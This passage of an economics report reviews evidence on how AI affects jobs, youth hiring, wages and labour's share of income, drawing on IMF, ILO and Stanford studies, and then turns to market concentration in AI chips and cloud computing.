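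Between 2013 and 2023, each one-percentage-point increase in the share of vacancies listing new skills raised average hourly wages by 2.3 per cent and employment by 1.3 per cent. That share rose by 3.3 points over the decade, which implies gains of about 7.6 per cent in wages and 4.3 per cent in employment. Georgieva (2026) repeated the 1.3 per cent figure for a wider audience in *New Skills and AI Are Reshaping the Future of Work*.

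The 4.3 per cent gain in employment comes from a comparison between places, so it does not show that new skills created jobs in the country as a whole. Some of the extra jobs probably went to people who moved in. Jaumotte and colleagues estimate that the effect on population was 5.3 per cent. If both figures refer to the same rise in skills, the share of residents with a job did not increase.

Managers, engineers and others in high-skill occupations gained most. Low-skill workers also gained, probably because better-paid residents spent more on local services. White-collar and blue-collar workers in middle-skill occupations saw no significant gain in jobs or pay.

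In Germany the same method gave a different result for employment. Across 96 German commuting zones between 2019 and 2023, each additional point of new-skill vacancies raised wages by 0.9 per cent but had no significant effect on the number of jobs. Four years may be too short for an effect to appear, and German employers adjust their workforces slowly. Where union coverage was lowest, wages rose and employment fell. The effect on employment was significantly better where unions had been stronger, perhaps because the unions accepted smaller pay rises to protect jobs.

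### Fewer jobs in exposed occupations where AI skills spread

The results for AI skills alone are less favourable. Jaumotte and colleagues followed US commuting zones from three years before AI skills appeared in local job vacancies to five years afterwards, and compared zones where demand for these skills rose by different amounts. They divided workers into the IMF's groups by exposure and complementarity.

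The losses were in occupations with high exposure and low complementarity, which account for about 30 per cent of employment. After five years, employment in these occupations was 6.3 per cent lower for each additional percentage point of demand for AI skills. Demand rose by 0.57 points, so the predicted loss is 6.3 × 0.57, or about 3.6 per cent. An area that would have had 10,000 such workers would instead have about 9,640. Slower hiring over five years could produce this difference without any dismissals.

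Highly exposed occupations with high complementarity showed no significant change. Employment in low-exposure occupations was 4 to 5 per cent lower in the first and third years but not significantly different in the others. The economists suggest this erratic pattern may reflect spillovers from losses elsewhere. Wages did not change significantly overall, although they were modestly lower in the most vulnerable occupations after two to three years.

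AI skills did not raise total local employment, whereas new skills unrelated to AI did. The loss in the vulnerable group is only about 1 per cent of all local jobs (3.6 per cent of 30 per cent), which is hard to detect because total employment changes for many other reasons.

Earlier IMF research found a similar pattern in vacancies. Pizzinelli and colleagues, whose results the January note repeats, compared US areas by the share of local firms using AI in 2019. Where that share was 0.18 percentage points higher, roughly the difference between Boston and Portland, Oregon, vacancies in the most vulnerable occupations grew 2.5 per cent less by 2023 than vacancies in exposed occupations with high complementarity.

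### Whether the IMF results show cause and effect

The evidence for a causal effect is stronger for new skills in general than for AI skills. The US and German estimates both use instrumental variables, and Jaumotte and colleagues report that their instruments predict the spread of skills well and pass the Hansen J-test, a standard test of validity.

That test checks whether different instruments give compatible answers, so it can miss an error they share. The Californian and British instruments both rely on the same local mix of occupations. Areas with many engineers and managers may have prospered after 2013 for other reasons, such as cheap finance for technology companies, in which case estimates from both instruments would overstate the effect of the new skills. The economists control for industry, education and demographics, which reduces this risk but does not remove it.

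The estimate for AI skills depends mainly on timing and assumes that employment in places with rising demand for these skills would otherwise have followed the same path as elsewhere. That assumption may not hold, because AI specialists cluster in technology centres, where high housing costs and remote work may have pushed out clerical jobs anyway. The economists write only that AI skills are "linked to" lower employment. The result gives reason to expect losses in these occupations, but the 3.6 per cent should not be taken as a measured effect of AI.

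It is also weak evidence about generative AI. The note came out in January 2026, so any area with five years of data had its first AI skills by the start of 2021, nearly two years before the release of ChatGPT. The losses therefore followed an earlier generation of AI, mostly systems for prediction and classification. Today's models can do far more of an office worker's tasks, so the estimate could be too low for them, but these data are not enough to calculate by how much.

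### Employer demand in Asia and the Pacific

The second chapter of the IMF's October 2026 regional outlook for Asia and the Pacific has more recent data, drawn from about 40 million online job advertisements in 19 economies. Employer demand has fallen by nearly 10 per cent in the more exposed occupations relative to the less exposed ones since ChatGPT launched in November 2022, according to webindia123's *AI reshapes labour demand across Asia, posing challenges for job creation* (2026).

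Lee (2026), in *IMF 아시아 AI 일자리 보고서*, a Korean analysis of the chapter, reports that IMF staff compared job advertisements for more and less exposed occupations within the same country, industry and month, using data up to April 2026. They also accounted for whether people could do a job from home, since many exposed jobs are office jobs that boomed during the pandemic. The two groups of occupations moved almost together until ChatGPT appeared, and the exposed group began to fall behind in 2024 and 2025.

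Demand for exposed occupations can fall by 10 per cent relative to less exposed ones even if the number of advertisements for exposed occupations hardly changes. This would happen if, for example, advertisements for exposed occupations fell from 100 to 99 while those for less exposed occupations rose from 100 to 110 (99 / 110 = 0.9). Georgieva left out the comparison in the October post, stating only that employer demand had declined by about 10 per cent in highly exposed occupations.

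The gap has since stopped widening. Lee reports that IMF staff compared the hiring figures with measurements by METR, a research group that estimates the length of tasks AI can complete, based on how long they would take a person. Demand fell around the time AI could handle one-hour tasks, but it did not fall further when AI could handle day-long tasks.

IMF staff attribute this to new demand. Job advertisements in exposed occupations increasingly ask for skills such as building AI agents, programs that carry out several steps of a task by themselves. Divya Kirti, an economist in the IMF's Asia and Pacific Department, said employers still want people in these jobs but want them to use AI to do more. In *AI reshapes global labor market, opens new paths to entrepreneurship*, Liu (2026) reported this comment from the IMF's annual meetings in Bangkok.

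Slow adoption could produce the same plateau. Only about 6 per cent of firms in the Asian data advertise for AI skills. This understates how many use AI, but it suggests that many employers have not yet reorganised their work around it. If so, vacancies in early 2026 may reflect what AI could do a year or two earlier, in which case the plateau would not last.

Firms that ask for AI skills have increased their hiring faster than other firms, even in highly exposed occupations. This is encouraging for their staff and applicants, but it does not show whether total employment rises. Jaumotte and colleagues point out that similar evidence from France, where firms that adopt AI are also more likely to expand hiring, leaves out jobs lost at competitors that fall behind. The causation may also run the other way, if growing firms are the ones that can afford to experiment with AI.

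Higher interest rates are the obvious alternative explanation for the fall in demand. Comparing jobs within the same country and month removes any effect that higher rates have on all jobs equally, but not any additional effect they may have on jobs exposed to AI. For example, a software company that can no longer borrow cheaply may cancel a new product and its plans to hire developers for it, but still replace a receptionist who leaves. Comparing jobs within the same industry does not solve this problem, because both jobs are at the same company.

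US interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released, so a gap caused by borrowing costs might have opened earlier than the one in the IMF data. But hiring can respond to interest rates after a long delay, and Lee points out that rates were high and growth was slow in 2024 and 2025, when the gap appeared.

The World Bank's *Is AI adoption impacting job markets in South Asia?* describes a different sequence in that region, where advertisements for more exposed jobs fell "immediately and substantially" after ChatGPT's release, compared with the trend for less exposed jobs. Few firms could have replaced staff with a chatbot within weeks. Employers may have paused hiring while they waited to see what AI could do, or the technology slump of late 2022 may have reached the region's software exporters. But the cutbacks were concentrated in the exposed jobs with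 the lowest complementarity, as would be expected from an AI effect but not from a general slump.

### Young workers and first jobs

A hiring slowdown affects young people first because they are the ones looking for a job. An employer might keep an experienced clerk but not fill the next vacancy. Young people are also more likely than older workers to be in occupations with high exposure to AI and low complementarity with it. Jaumotte and colleagues note that these jobs are often the first step in a career.

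The best-known evidence comes from the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, who use US payroll records. In 2025 they found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent in relative terms since ChatGPT's release. Employment was stable or growing among more experienced workers in the same occupations, and in less exposed fields. In August 2026 they estimated the shortfall for young workers at 19 per cent but found no widespread displacement of workers.

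The comparison addresses some of the rival explanations. The 2025 estimate allows for shocks to individual firms, so it does not simply reflect the troubles of companies that employ many young programmers. The age pattern is some evidence against a general fall in demand for software, which should also reduce the employment of experienced developers, though not necessarily by as much. Employers that hired too many people in 2021 and 2022 could also correct the mistake by hiring no graduates for a few years, which would produce much the same payroll data.

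France shows a similar pattern in hiring. The Banque de France reported in *Generative AI* (October 2026) that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. Permanent hiring is a sensitive indicator because employers who are unsure about the future tend to avoid permanent contracts. Its weakness is that it cannot distinguish uncertainty about AI from uncertainty about the next year's orders.

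Statistics Canada was more sceptical. In November 2026 it found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to Head Topics in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*. A weak economy would reduce hiring in both kinds of job, while AI would mainly make the fall larger in exposed jobs.

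The Canadian and American findings can therefore both be correct. If youth hiring falls by 15 per cent in unexposed jobs and by 20 per cent in exposed jobs, most of the fall in exposed jobs has some cause other than AI, but AI or something else may have caused the other 5 points. Headlines about the decline in youth hiring usually refer to the total fall in exposed jobs.

In South Korea, the number of jobs held by people aged 15 to 29 fell by 211,000 between July 2022 and July 2025, and 98.6 per cent of the loss was in industries highly exposed to AI, according to Bank of Korea figures cited by Lee. Over the same period, people in their fifties gained 209,000 jobs. But South Korea's young population is shrinking, and Korean experts disagree about whether the central bank's method can identify AI as the cause.

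The ILO has also become more concerned about young people. In a July 2026 study of South-East Asia, the ILO (2026) found that employment in highly exposed occupations was still growing across the region and saw no evidence of large-scale job losses from generative AI. In some of those occupations, however, employment had grown more slowly for young workers than for adults. A month later, the ILO concluded that AI makes it harder for young people to land a first job, as reported in Swissinfo's *AI inhibits job prospects of young people, says Geneva-based ILO* (2026).

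Population growth and the weak world economy also make good jobs harder to find in poorer countries. According to the IMF's *Graduating into Uncertainty* (2026), about 1.2 billion people will enter the labour market in developing economies over the next decade, compared with about 500 million half a century ago. Global growth is about a third lower than at the turn of the century. Young people in these countries would struggle to find good jobs even without AI, so a rise in youth unemployment there is weak evidence of an AI effect unless the rise is larger in occupations exposed to AI.

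### How the ILO and the IMF interpret the evidence

Houngbo, the ILO's Director-General, concluded in *A moment of choice* that AI is so far changing tasks and how work is organised more than it is eliminating jobs on a large scale. He added that it was too early to see the full effects in labour-market data, and cited the Stanford study of 2025 for signs of a decline in junior positions in information technology and finance.

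The conclusion agrees with the employment data from South-East Asia and France, but the evidence Houngbo presents before it is mainly the ILO's exposure index, which does not record what employers have done.

In Bangkok on 12 October 2026, IMF Managing Director Georgieva said of AI's effect on work, "It is a slow-moving tsunami, but [a] tsunami nonetheless", as quoted in The Irish Times' *‘A slow-moving tsunami’* (2026). Three days later, Georgieva seemed to contradict this by writing that so far there is "no apparent impact on the job market", but added that the nature of work is changing and that this will probably accelerate.

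At the Bangkok event, Georgieva also called it a myth that AI is reducing demand for people. Georgieva said that AI is shifting that demand for now, though this may not hold in future, and that the people to worry about first are those entering the labour market. *IMF chief warns AI's 'slow-moving tsunami' is coming* (Fore, 2026) reports these remarks and gives figures for Singapore, whose president shared the stage. The share of Singapore's new university graduates who found full-time work fell from 79.4 per cent in 2024 to 74.4 per cent in 2025.

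The two statements are compatible if "the job market" means total employment. Total employment responds slowly to hiring because most people keep their jobs from one year to the next. Suppose a country has 20 million workers, of whom 1 million are clerks. Each year 10 per cent of the clerks leave, and employers normally hire 100,000 replacements. If employers then cut this hiring by 10 per cent to 90,000 a year, the number of clerks after t years is:

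N(t) = 900,000 + 100,000 × 0.9ᵗ

After one year there are 990,000 clerks, 1 per cent fewer than at the start. Total employment falls by 0.05 per cent, which is too little for any national survey to detect. After five years there are about 959,000 clerks, and the number eventually settles at 900,000. People who would have become clerks notice the change at once, but it takes years to show up in total employment, and never does if they find other work.

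It is uncertain whether workers can find other work. According to Lee, IMF staff estimate that only about 5 per cent of workers in Asia change occupation in a year, and they saw no movement towards occupations less exposed to AI.

Taken literally, though, the sentence in Georgieva's October post goes too far. The same post cites the fall in employer demand in Asia, and her January post reported emerging US evidence that generative AI reduces entry-level hiring. Vacancies and first jobs are part of the job market, so it would be more accurate to say that no effect is yet apparent in total employment.

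Even that narrower statement could prove wrong. The clearest sign would be a fall in employment in exposed occupations, relative to others, among workers of all ages and in several countries at once. More dismissals and longer unemployment among experienced clerks and accountants would also count against it. Job advertisements alone could not show whether it is wrong, because a firm can stop advertising and still keep all its staff.

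The tsunami warning is harder to test because it includes no date or size. It would look mistaken if many more firms adopted AI and the gap in vacancies stayed near 10 per cent or closed. It would also look weaker if Americans who were 22 to 25 in 2023 reached their late twenties with the same jobs and pay as earlier generations had at that age. Researchers can check this only by following the same people for years.

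Lower interest rates and stronger growth would help to separate the explanations for the fall in junior hiring. If expensive credit and weak demand caused it, hiring should recover as quickly in occupations exposed to AI as in others. If AI caused it, the gap between exposed and other occupations should remain, and should be widest at the firms that use AI most.

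## How AI can move income from workers to owners of capital

Workers can keep their jobs and still receive a smaller share of what the economy produces. A firm that installs AI might move its clerks to other work at the same pay, sell more, and keep most of the extra revenue as profit. This shift would not appear in employment data. IMF economists study this possibility with a task-based model, which treats production as a set of tasks that either labour or capital performs. AI counts as capital because people own it and earn a return on it.

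### Tasks, output and wages

In the model, a firm gives a task to AI when AI does it more cheaply than a worker, and workers then earn nothing from that task. The lower cost lets the firm cut its price and sell more. Total output grows, which raises demand for the tasks that people still do. New tasks may also appear over time. Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli (2025), in *AI Adoption and Inequality*, give the examples of social media managers and app developers, occupations that nobody could have predicted before the internet.

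Suppose an economy produces 1,000 dollars' worth of goods from 20 tasks, with 50 dollars going to each task. Workers do 12 tasks and earn 600 dollars. Machines do the other 8, and their owners earn 400 dollars. AI then takes over one of the workers' tasks, leaving workers with 11, and their share of income falls from 60 to 55 per cent. If output stayed the same, total wages would fall to 550 dollars. But if lower costs raise output to 1,120 dollars, total wages rise by 2.7 per cent, to 616 dollars, while capital income rises by 26 per cent, to 504 dollars.

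In this example, workers break even if output rises by 9.1 per cent, to about 1,091 dollars (600 / 0.55). If it rises by only 5 per cent, they earn 577.50 dollars, less than the 600 they earned before. The worst technology for workers as a group is therefore one that costs only slightly less than they do, because it displaces as much labour as a very cheap one but adds little to output. A new task helps workers at any level of output. If people take on a 21st task as valuable as the others, they do 12 of the 21 tasks, and their share recovers to 57 per cent. With output at 1,120 dollars, they earn 640.

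Rockall and colleagues write the wage in each sector as:

w = (1 − α) × η × Y / l

Here α is the share of the sector's tasks that capital performs, η is the sector's weight in total output, Y is total output and l is the sector's amount of labour. AI pushes the wage down by raising α and up by raising Y. It can also raise η by making the remaining human tasks more valuable, which is how the model represents complementarity. The sector weights add up to 1, so a higher η for lawyers means a lower η for at least one other sector.

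In the model, owners of capital gain because demand for capital grows faster than its supply, which raises the return on it. Higher markups can also reduce labour's share, but firms in the model compete perfectly, so these results do not depend on markups or market concentration.

### The IMF's simulations for the United Kingdom

Rockall and colleagues applied the model to the United Kingdom, using the Wealth and Assets Survey for April 2016 to March 2020. The survey records what people own as well as what they earn, so the economists could work out who would gain from higher returns on capital. Their sample has 28,588 employees in 14,780 households and excludes the self-employed.

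The paper ranks occupations by the AIOE, the index behind the IMF's estimate that 40 per cent of jobs are exposed, and counts the highest-ranked ones, which together make up 30 per cent of hours worked, as exposed. It does the same for earlier automation, using an index of routine tasks. About 60 per cent of workers at the 90th percentile of income are exposed to AI, compared with 15 per cent at the 10th percentile. Earlier automation had the opposite pattern, exposing nearly half of the lowest-income workers and fewer than a fifth of those with high incomes.

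High earners also own the most wealth, and they keep more of it in shares, corporate bonds and pensions whose value depends on investment returns. All of these assets may gain from AI.

Nobody knows how far AI will raise capital's share of income, so the economists assumed a figure. Capital's share in the United Kingdom rose by 5.5 percentage points between 1980 and 2014, and in their baseline, AI causes the same rise between 2014 and 2048. They also assumed that a firm saves 30 per cent when capital takes over a task.

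The table gives the results, with changes in the Gini coefficients and the capital share in percentage points and changes in output and average wages in per cent. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 100, where one person has everything.

| Scenario | Wage Gini | Wealth Gini | Capital share | Output | Average wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
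| Earlier automation | +2.05 | +6.89 | +5.5 | +9.6 | +0.2 |
| AI, baseline | −1.73 | +7.18 | +5.5 | +10.6 | +0.2 |
| AI with complementarity | −0.22 | +7.16 | +5.5 | +10.6 | +0.2 |
| AI with complementarity and extra productivity | −0.22 | +7.16 | +5.5 | +12.2 | +1.6 |
| AI, firms choose how much to adopt | −3.91 | +13.67 | +10.2 | +20.7 | −0.5 |

In the baseline, almost all of the extra output goes to owners of capital. The figures imply that workers start with about 58.5 per cent of income, or 58.5 if output is 100. After AI, output is 110.6 and workers' share is 53 per cent, so they earn 58.6. The income of capital owners rises from 41.5 to 52. This result follows largely from the assumptions, since a 5.5-point fall in labour's share cancels out workers' gains from the first 10 per cent of growth.

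The assumed 5.5-point fall in labour's share may also be too large for a purely technological change. Cazzaniga and colleagues, who use the same figure in the IMF's 2024 note, attribute the historical fall mainly to automation but partly to trade, higher markups and weaker unions. If automation caused only 4 of the 5.5 points, for example, a repeat of its effect would lower labour's share by only 4 points.

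### Why wage inequality can fall while wealth inequality rises

In the baseline, AI takes over some of highly paid workers' tasks, and their wages fall. Low-paid workers lose few tasks and benefit from higher output. The wage gap narrows, but the highly paid workers are also the ones who own shares.

AI can narrow the gap between two people's wages while widening the gap between their total incomes. For example, a manager might earn £80,000 in wages and £20,000 from investments, while a cleaner earns £20,000 in wages and owns nothing. If AI cuts the manager's wage by 5 per cent and raises the cleaner's by 3 per cent, the manager's wage falls from 4 times the cleaner's to 3.7 times (£76,000 against £20,600). But if AI also raises the manager's investment income by 40 per cent, the manager's total income rises to £104,000, and the ratio between their total incomes rises from 5 to slightly more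 than 5. The manager can save part of the increase and own more capital later, while the cleaner will probably spend the extra £600 on living costs.

AI complements middle and high earners most. It makes their remaining tasks more valuable, so their wages fall less, while workers with little complementarity receive a smaller share of the gains. Wage inequality therefore falls less than it would without complementarity, and the wage Gini hardly changes. The wealth Gini rises by about 7 points with or without complementarity.

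The baseline also assumes that firms use AI for every task it can perform. Rockall and colleagues built a second version in which firms compare costs, partly so that they could study taxes on capital income. Tasks in this version differ in complexity, q. A worker needs the same amount of time for any task, but the capital required rises with complexity. Firms use capital up to the point where the two cost the same:

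q* = (w / ψR)^(1/λ)

The cost of labour per unit of work is w/ψ, R is the cost of capital, and λ determines how steeply the capital requirement rises as tasks get more complex. The economists set λ at 3, so if one sector's labour costs eight times as much as another's, its firms use capital for tasks up to twice as complex.

Firms can also pay for a new technology that reduces the capital a task needs. They would buy it for moderately complex tasks, because machines already do very simple tasks cheaply and people still cost less for the most complex ones. The saving is largest where staff are expensive. For example, an AI system that costs £30 for a piece of work would replace someone who charges £100, but not someone who charges £20.

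In this version of the model, firms have more reason to use AI where wages are high, and they adopt much more of it than in the baseline. Capital's share of income rises by 10.2 percentage points instead of 5.5. Output grows by 20.7 per cent, but average wages fall slightly. The additional displacement is concentrated among high earners, so the wage Gini falls further than in the baseline. But the return on capital also rises further, and the wealth Gini rises by almost twice as much. For earlier automation, the two versions give similar results, partly because the economists fitted both to the same historical data.

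This version assumes that the cost of adopting AI falls by 80 per cent by 2048, as the quality-adjusted price of industrial robots did between 1980 and 2014. The price of some advanced models has fallen much faster, by 99 per cent according to the IMF's workshop note, but firms must also pay to reorganise their work, so total adoption costs have probably fallen less. Even so, 80 per cent over 34 years now looks slow, and a faster fall would move more income to capital.

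### What the model leaves out

Workers in the model cannot lose their jobs or change occupation. When AI does half of an accountant's tasks, the accountant keeps the job at lower pay. In practice, one accountant might keep full pay while another loses the job, which would increase inequality among people who started with similar wages. The predicted fall in wage inequality is therefore probably too large.

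The model also leaves out new tasks, so it understates labour's share of income if AI creates many of them. Only 10 per cent of households in the model can invest in capital, a figure chosen to match British data on wealth. The result would be weaker in a country where pension funds spread share ownership more widely.

Rockall and colleagues compared the model's results for automation with the change in British wages from 1980 to 2014. The fit was fairly good except at the bottom, where wages fell less than predicted. They suggest that the national minimum wage was part of the reason. The comparison gives some support to the model's account of how automation affected wages, but it cannot confirm the size of the future AI effect, which the researchers assumed.

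Althoff and Reichardt (2026) relax one of the strictest assumptions by letting workers learn skills and move between occupations. In their model, generative AI raises average wages by 21 per cent and substantially reduces wage inequality, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AI, labor markets, and wages* (2026). The whole reduction comes from "simplification", their term for AI lowering the skill a task requires, so that more people can do well-paid work. The IMF model has no such effect. Wage inequality may fall in both models, but average wages barely move in the IMF baseline.

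Karina Doorley of Ireland's Economic and Social Research Institute, however, said in *Challenges and opportunities posed by artificial intelligence for income inequality* that income inequality is likely to rise in any AI adoption scenario. The Irish study includes job losses and measures total income, whereas the IMF result for wages excludes both unemployment and income from capital. A government that looked only at the wage Gini could conclude that AI was reducing inequality while the gap in total income widened.

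### The IMF's scenarios of 2024

Cazzaniga and colleagues used an earlier version of the British model. In all three of their scenarios, labour's share of income falls by 5.5 percentage points. The scenarios differ in how strongly AI complements workers and how much it raises productivity.

With low complementarity, output rises by almost 10 per cent and inequality in labour income falls, because high earners lose more from displacement than they gain. With high complementarity, output rises by about the same amount, but total income falls by 2 per cent for low-income workers and rises by almost 8 per cent for those at the top. The share of high earners who lose out drops from almost 15 per cent to less than 5 per cent.

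The third scenario adds a larger productivity gain, which the economists assume raises workers' annual productivity growth by close to 1.5 percentage points for the first ten years. Output rises by 16 per cent, and everyone's income increases, from 2 per cent for low-income workers to almost 14 per cent for those at the top. The same assumed fall in labour's share can therefore leave poorer workers worse off or better off, depending on the size of the productivity gain.

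Under high complementarity, inequality in labour income rises in the 2024 note, but the wage Gini falls by 0.22 points in the 2025 paper. These opposite results come from related versions of one model, built by overlapping teams, so neither is a reliable forecast of wage inequality. Wealth inequality rises in every scenario of both papers. This result is more robust, but it depends on the assumptions, shared by all the scenarios, that AI raises capital's share of income and that ownership remains concentrated among high earners.

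### What the ILO has measured

The ILO's evidence comes from national accounts and labour force surveys. In September 2024, the ILO estimated that labour's share of world income had fallen by 1.6 percentage points since 2004, to 52.3 per cent. Celeste Drake, its Deputy Director-General, said at the report's press conference that workers would have earned 2.4 trillion dollars more in 2024, adjusted for price differences between countries, if the share had stayed at its 2004 level (ILO 2024).

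As in the example with 20 tasks, workers earned more even though their share of total income fell. Between 2004 and 2024, output per hour grew by 58 per cent in real terms and labour income per hour by 53 per cent. These rates imply that labour's share fell from 53.9 per cent to about 52.2 per cent (53.9 × 1.53 / 1.58), close to the ILO's estimate.

The ILO analysed the effects of "positive technological shocks", advances that raise productivity, in 36 mostly high-income countries from 2003 to 2019. After such a shock, output per hour rose and was still higher more than four years later. Employment and hours worked fell but recovered within a couple of years. Labour's share of income also fell, and stayed lower for more than four years.

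In the task-based model, displaced workers find other jobs, but capital continues to perform the tasks it has taken over. A recovery in employment would therefore not prove that workers had regained their former share of the gains.

The ILO's *World Employment and Social Outlook* (2025) revised the estimates of labour's share of income to 53.0 per cent in 2014 and 52.4 per cent in 2024. It put the shortfall at 1 trillion dollars, or about 290 dollars per worker. This is much less than the earlier 2.4 trillion, mainly because the comparison starts in 2014, after part of the fall had already happened.

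The newest figures, in the United Nations' *Reduced inequalities*, put labour's share of GDP at 53.0 per cent in 2015 and 52.6 per cent in 2025, a fall worth 196 dollars a year per worker. The indicator comes from the ILO, according to Our World in Data's *Labor share of gross domestic product (GDP)*. The fall of 0.4 percentage points is small compared with the uncertainty. Almost half of the world's workers are self-employed, and the ILO has to estimate their labour income from their characteristics. Steven Kapsos, who heads the ILO's data production, defended the method but acknowledged that more of the figure is estimated where self-employment is common.

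### Whether AI caused the fall

Most of the decline in labour's share of income came too early for generative AI to have caused it. Economists have documented the fall since the 1980s, and the ILO's 36-country analysis ends in 2019, before ChatGPT was released. Kapsos told a journalist that the analysis could not show AI's current effects, but that the ILO would expect labour's share to fall if generative AI behaved like earlier technological shocks. The UN News headline, *Tech progress, automation, AI, cut workers' share of wealth*, omitted that condition.

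Nearly 40 per cent of the fall in labour's share of global income since 2004 came in the pandemic years 2020 to 2022. The share was 52.9 per cent in 2019, rose briefly in 2020 and fell to 52.3 per cent by 2022, according to Human Resources Online's *Global labour income share continues to decline*. Inflation is a likely reason. Suppose workers receive 53 out of an income of 100. If prices rise by 8 per cent and wages by 6 per cent, income becomes 108 and wages 56.2, so labour's share drops to 52 per cent without any new technology. The share recovers when wages catch up.

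The newer UN figures fit this explanation. Labour's share of income fell most steeply in 2023, at the peak of post-pandemic inflation, and has gradually recovered since as real wages caught up, particularly in Europe and Northern America. The share was therefore rising in these rich regions while generative AI spread through their offices. AI may have slowed the recovery, but the global figures show no sign of a new fall.

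AI is also a poor explanation for where the declines were largest. Between 2015 and 2025 the largest were in small island developing states (1.9 points) and landlocked developing countries (1.5 points), where relatively few people do the office work most exposed to AI.

Drake told journalists that globalisation, the structure of labour markets, technology and the pandemic had all contributed, but that the ILO could not work out how much each had added. The ILO's evidence supports the view that technological progress can lower labour's share for years, but it does not justify attributing the 2.4 trillion dollars to AI, or even to technology as a whole.

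### The record low in the United States

In the United States, by contrast, labour's share is still falling. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that employees' pay and benefits came to 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, while corporate profits reached a record share. The year is on track to be the first since 1929 in which employees received less than half, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). The 1929 figure was 49.5 per cent, according to the official series in FRED's *Shares of gross domestic income*. These figures exclude the labour income of the self-employed, so they are not comparable with the ILO's.

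A second US measure covers businesses outside farming and goes back to 1947. On this measure, labour's share was 66.2 per cent at the end of 1960 and has mostly been between 54 and 57 per cent since 2010 (Phillips, 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*). Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* reported that it fell from 63.9 per cent in early 2000 to 52.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. Well over half of the 11-point drop since 2000 therefore happened before generative AI existed.

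AI could still have contributed to the latest part of the fall. The share dropped by 0.9 points between the first and second quarters of 2026, though a single quarter is weak evidence of a trend. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, argues that the productivity gains so far predate AI (Roytburg, 2026, *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*). If so, displacement by AI cannot explain much of the record low.

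Some of labour's lost share also went to homeowners, because national accounts credit them with the rent they would receive if they let their homes. *The false panic over workers declining share of income*, from the US technology policy think tank ITIF, reports that rental income grew by 92 per cent between early 2015 and early 2026, while wages and salaries grew by 68 per cent. Not every dollar lost to labour therefore becomes profit, but rent does not account for the record profit share. The growth rates alone also do not show how much rent lowered labour's share, because wages are a far larger part of income.

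AI may also be raising profits before it displaces many workers, since an investment boom raises earnings at companies that sell chips and data-centre capacity. Data by industry could help to separate the two effects. Displacement should lower labour's share of income most in industries that use AI heavily, such as insurance and software, while the boom should lower it mainly among the suppliers.

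## Why the supply of AI tends towards a few firms

AI reaches its users through a chain of suppliers, and some points in the chain have only one or two large sellers. *Unpacking the AI supply chain*, by the BIS economists Gambacorta and Shreeti (2025), divides the chain into five layers: chips, cloud computing, training data, foundation models and applications. A foundation model is a large pre-trained model that developers can adapt to many tasks.

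The insurer from the opening example would buy an application that processes claims. The application runs on a foundation model, which another company trained on large collections of text, using chips in a third company's data centre. Each company takes part of what the insurer pays, so any one of them with market power could take much of the gain.

### Chips

Most AI runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out thousands of calculations at once. Gambacorta and Shreeti put the American company Nvidia's share of the GPU market above 90 per cent. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) gives Nvidia about 70 per cent of a wider market that includes other AI chips. Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft now design chips for their own workloads, and servers with custom chips should make up 27.8 per cent of AI server shipments in 2026. A 70 per cent share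 alone still adds 4,900 points to the HHI concentration index, on which a market above 1,800 counts as highly concentrated.

Designing a leading chip takes thousands of engineers, years of research and hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* (2025). Nvidia also has an advantage in software because it sells its GPUs with CUDA, the industry-standard tools for running AI on them. A customer who buys another company's chips may have to rewrite and retest programs that work well on Nvidia's. AMD, Nvidia's closest rival, turned to AI chips later and has struggled to catch up, although it has since agreed to supply OpenAI.

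Nvidia's gross margin is above 70 per cent, so it spends less than 30 dollars producing every 100 dollars of chips it sells. That suggests considerable market power, but gross margin does not account for the cost of designing the chips.

Large technology companies that use custom chips depend less on Nvidia but still depend on its suppliers. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes both Nvidia's chips and these custom chips. In 2024 TSMC's management said that 99 per cent of the world's AI chips used its technology. Making the most advanced chips requires a type of lithography machine that only the Dutch company ASML sells. SK Hynix of South Korea has more than half of the market for the fast memory that AI chips need.

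China is partly a separate market because of restrictions on Nvidia's products. The OECD reports that Huawei had an estimated 28 per cent of AI chip sales in China in 2025, and Nvidia 54 per cent.

### Cloud computing

Most developers rent chips from cloud companies. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon had 26 per cent of world spending on cloud infrastructure, Microsoft 19 per cent and Google 16 per cent, according to Synergy Research Group figures cited in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). Alibaba and Oracle followed with 4 per cent each. If the smallest providers have about 1 per cent each, the HHI is about 1,370, well below the 1,800 threshold.

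Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* shows that the three leaders' combined share of the cloud market rose from 61 per cent in 2023 to 63 per cent in 2025. It is now back at 61 per cent. Gambacorta and Shreeti give a higher figure, nearly three-quarters, which dates from 2023 and covers only the rental of basic computing power and storage. World Commerce Review's *Big techs’ AI empire* describes this segment as the most relevant to AI.

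Both figures include much computing unrelated to AI. The research group Epoch AI estimates that five American hyperscalers (companies that run data centres on the largest scale) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute, meaning the processing capacity of specialised chips, at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. The five are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Google alone has roughly a quarter of the world total, mostly in chips of its own design. Ownership of AI chips has therefore become more concentrated, while the big three's share of cloud sales has hardly changed.

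New sellers have still entered the cloud market. SpaceX, which bought the AI developer xAI, has a 3 per cent share, and CoreWeave and Anthropic have 2 per cent each. They entered during a boom in which quarterly spending grew by 55 per cent in a year, to 168 billion dollars. Haranas reports that John Dinsdale, Synergy's chief analyst, expects many newcomers to struggle to make a profit and some to merge.

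### Training data, models and applications

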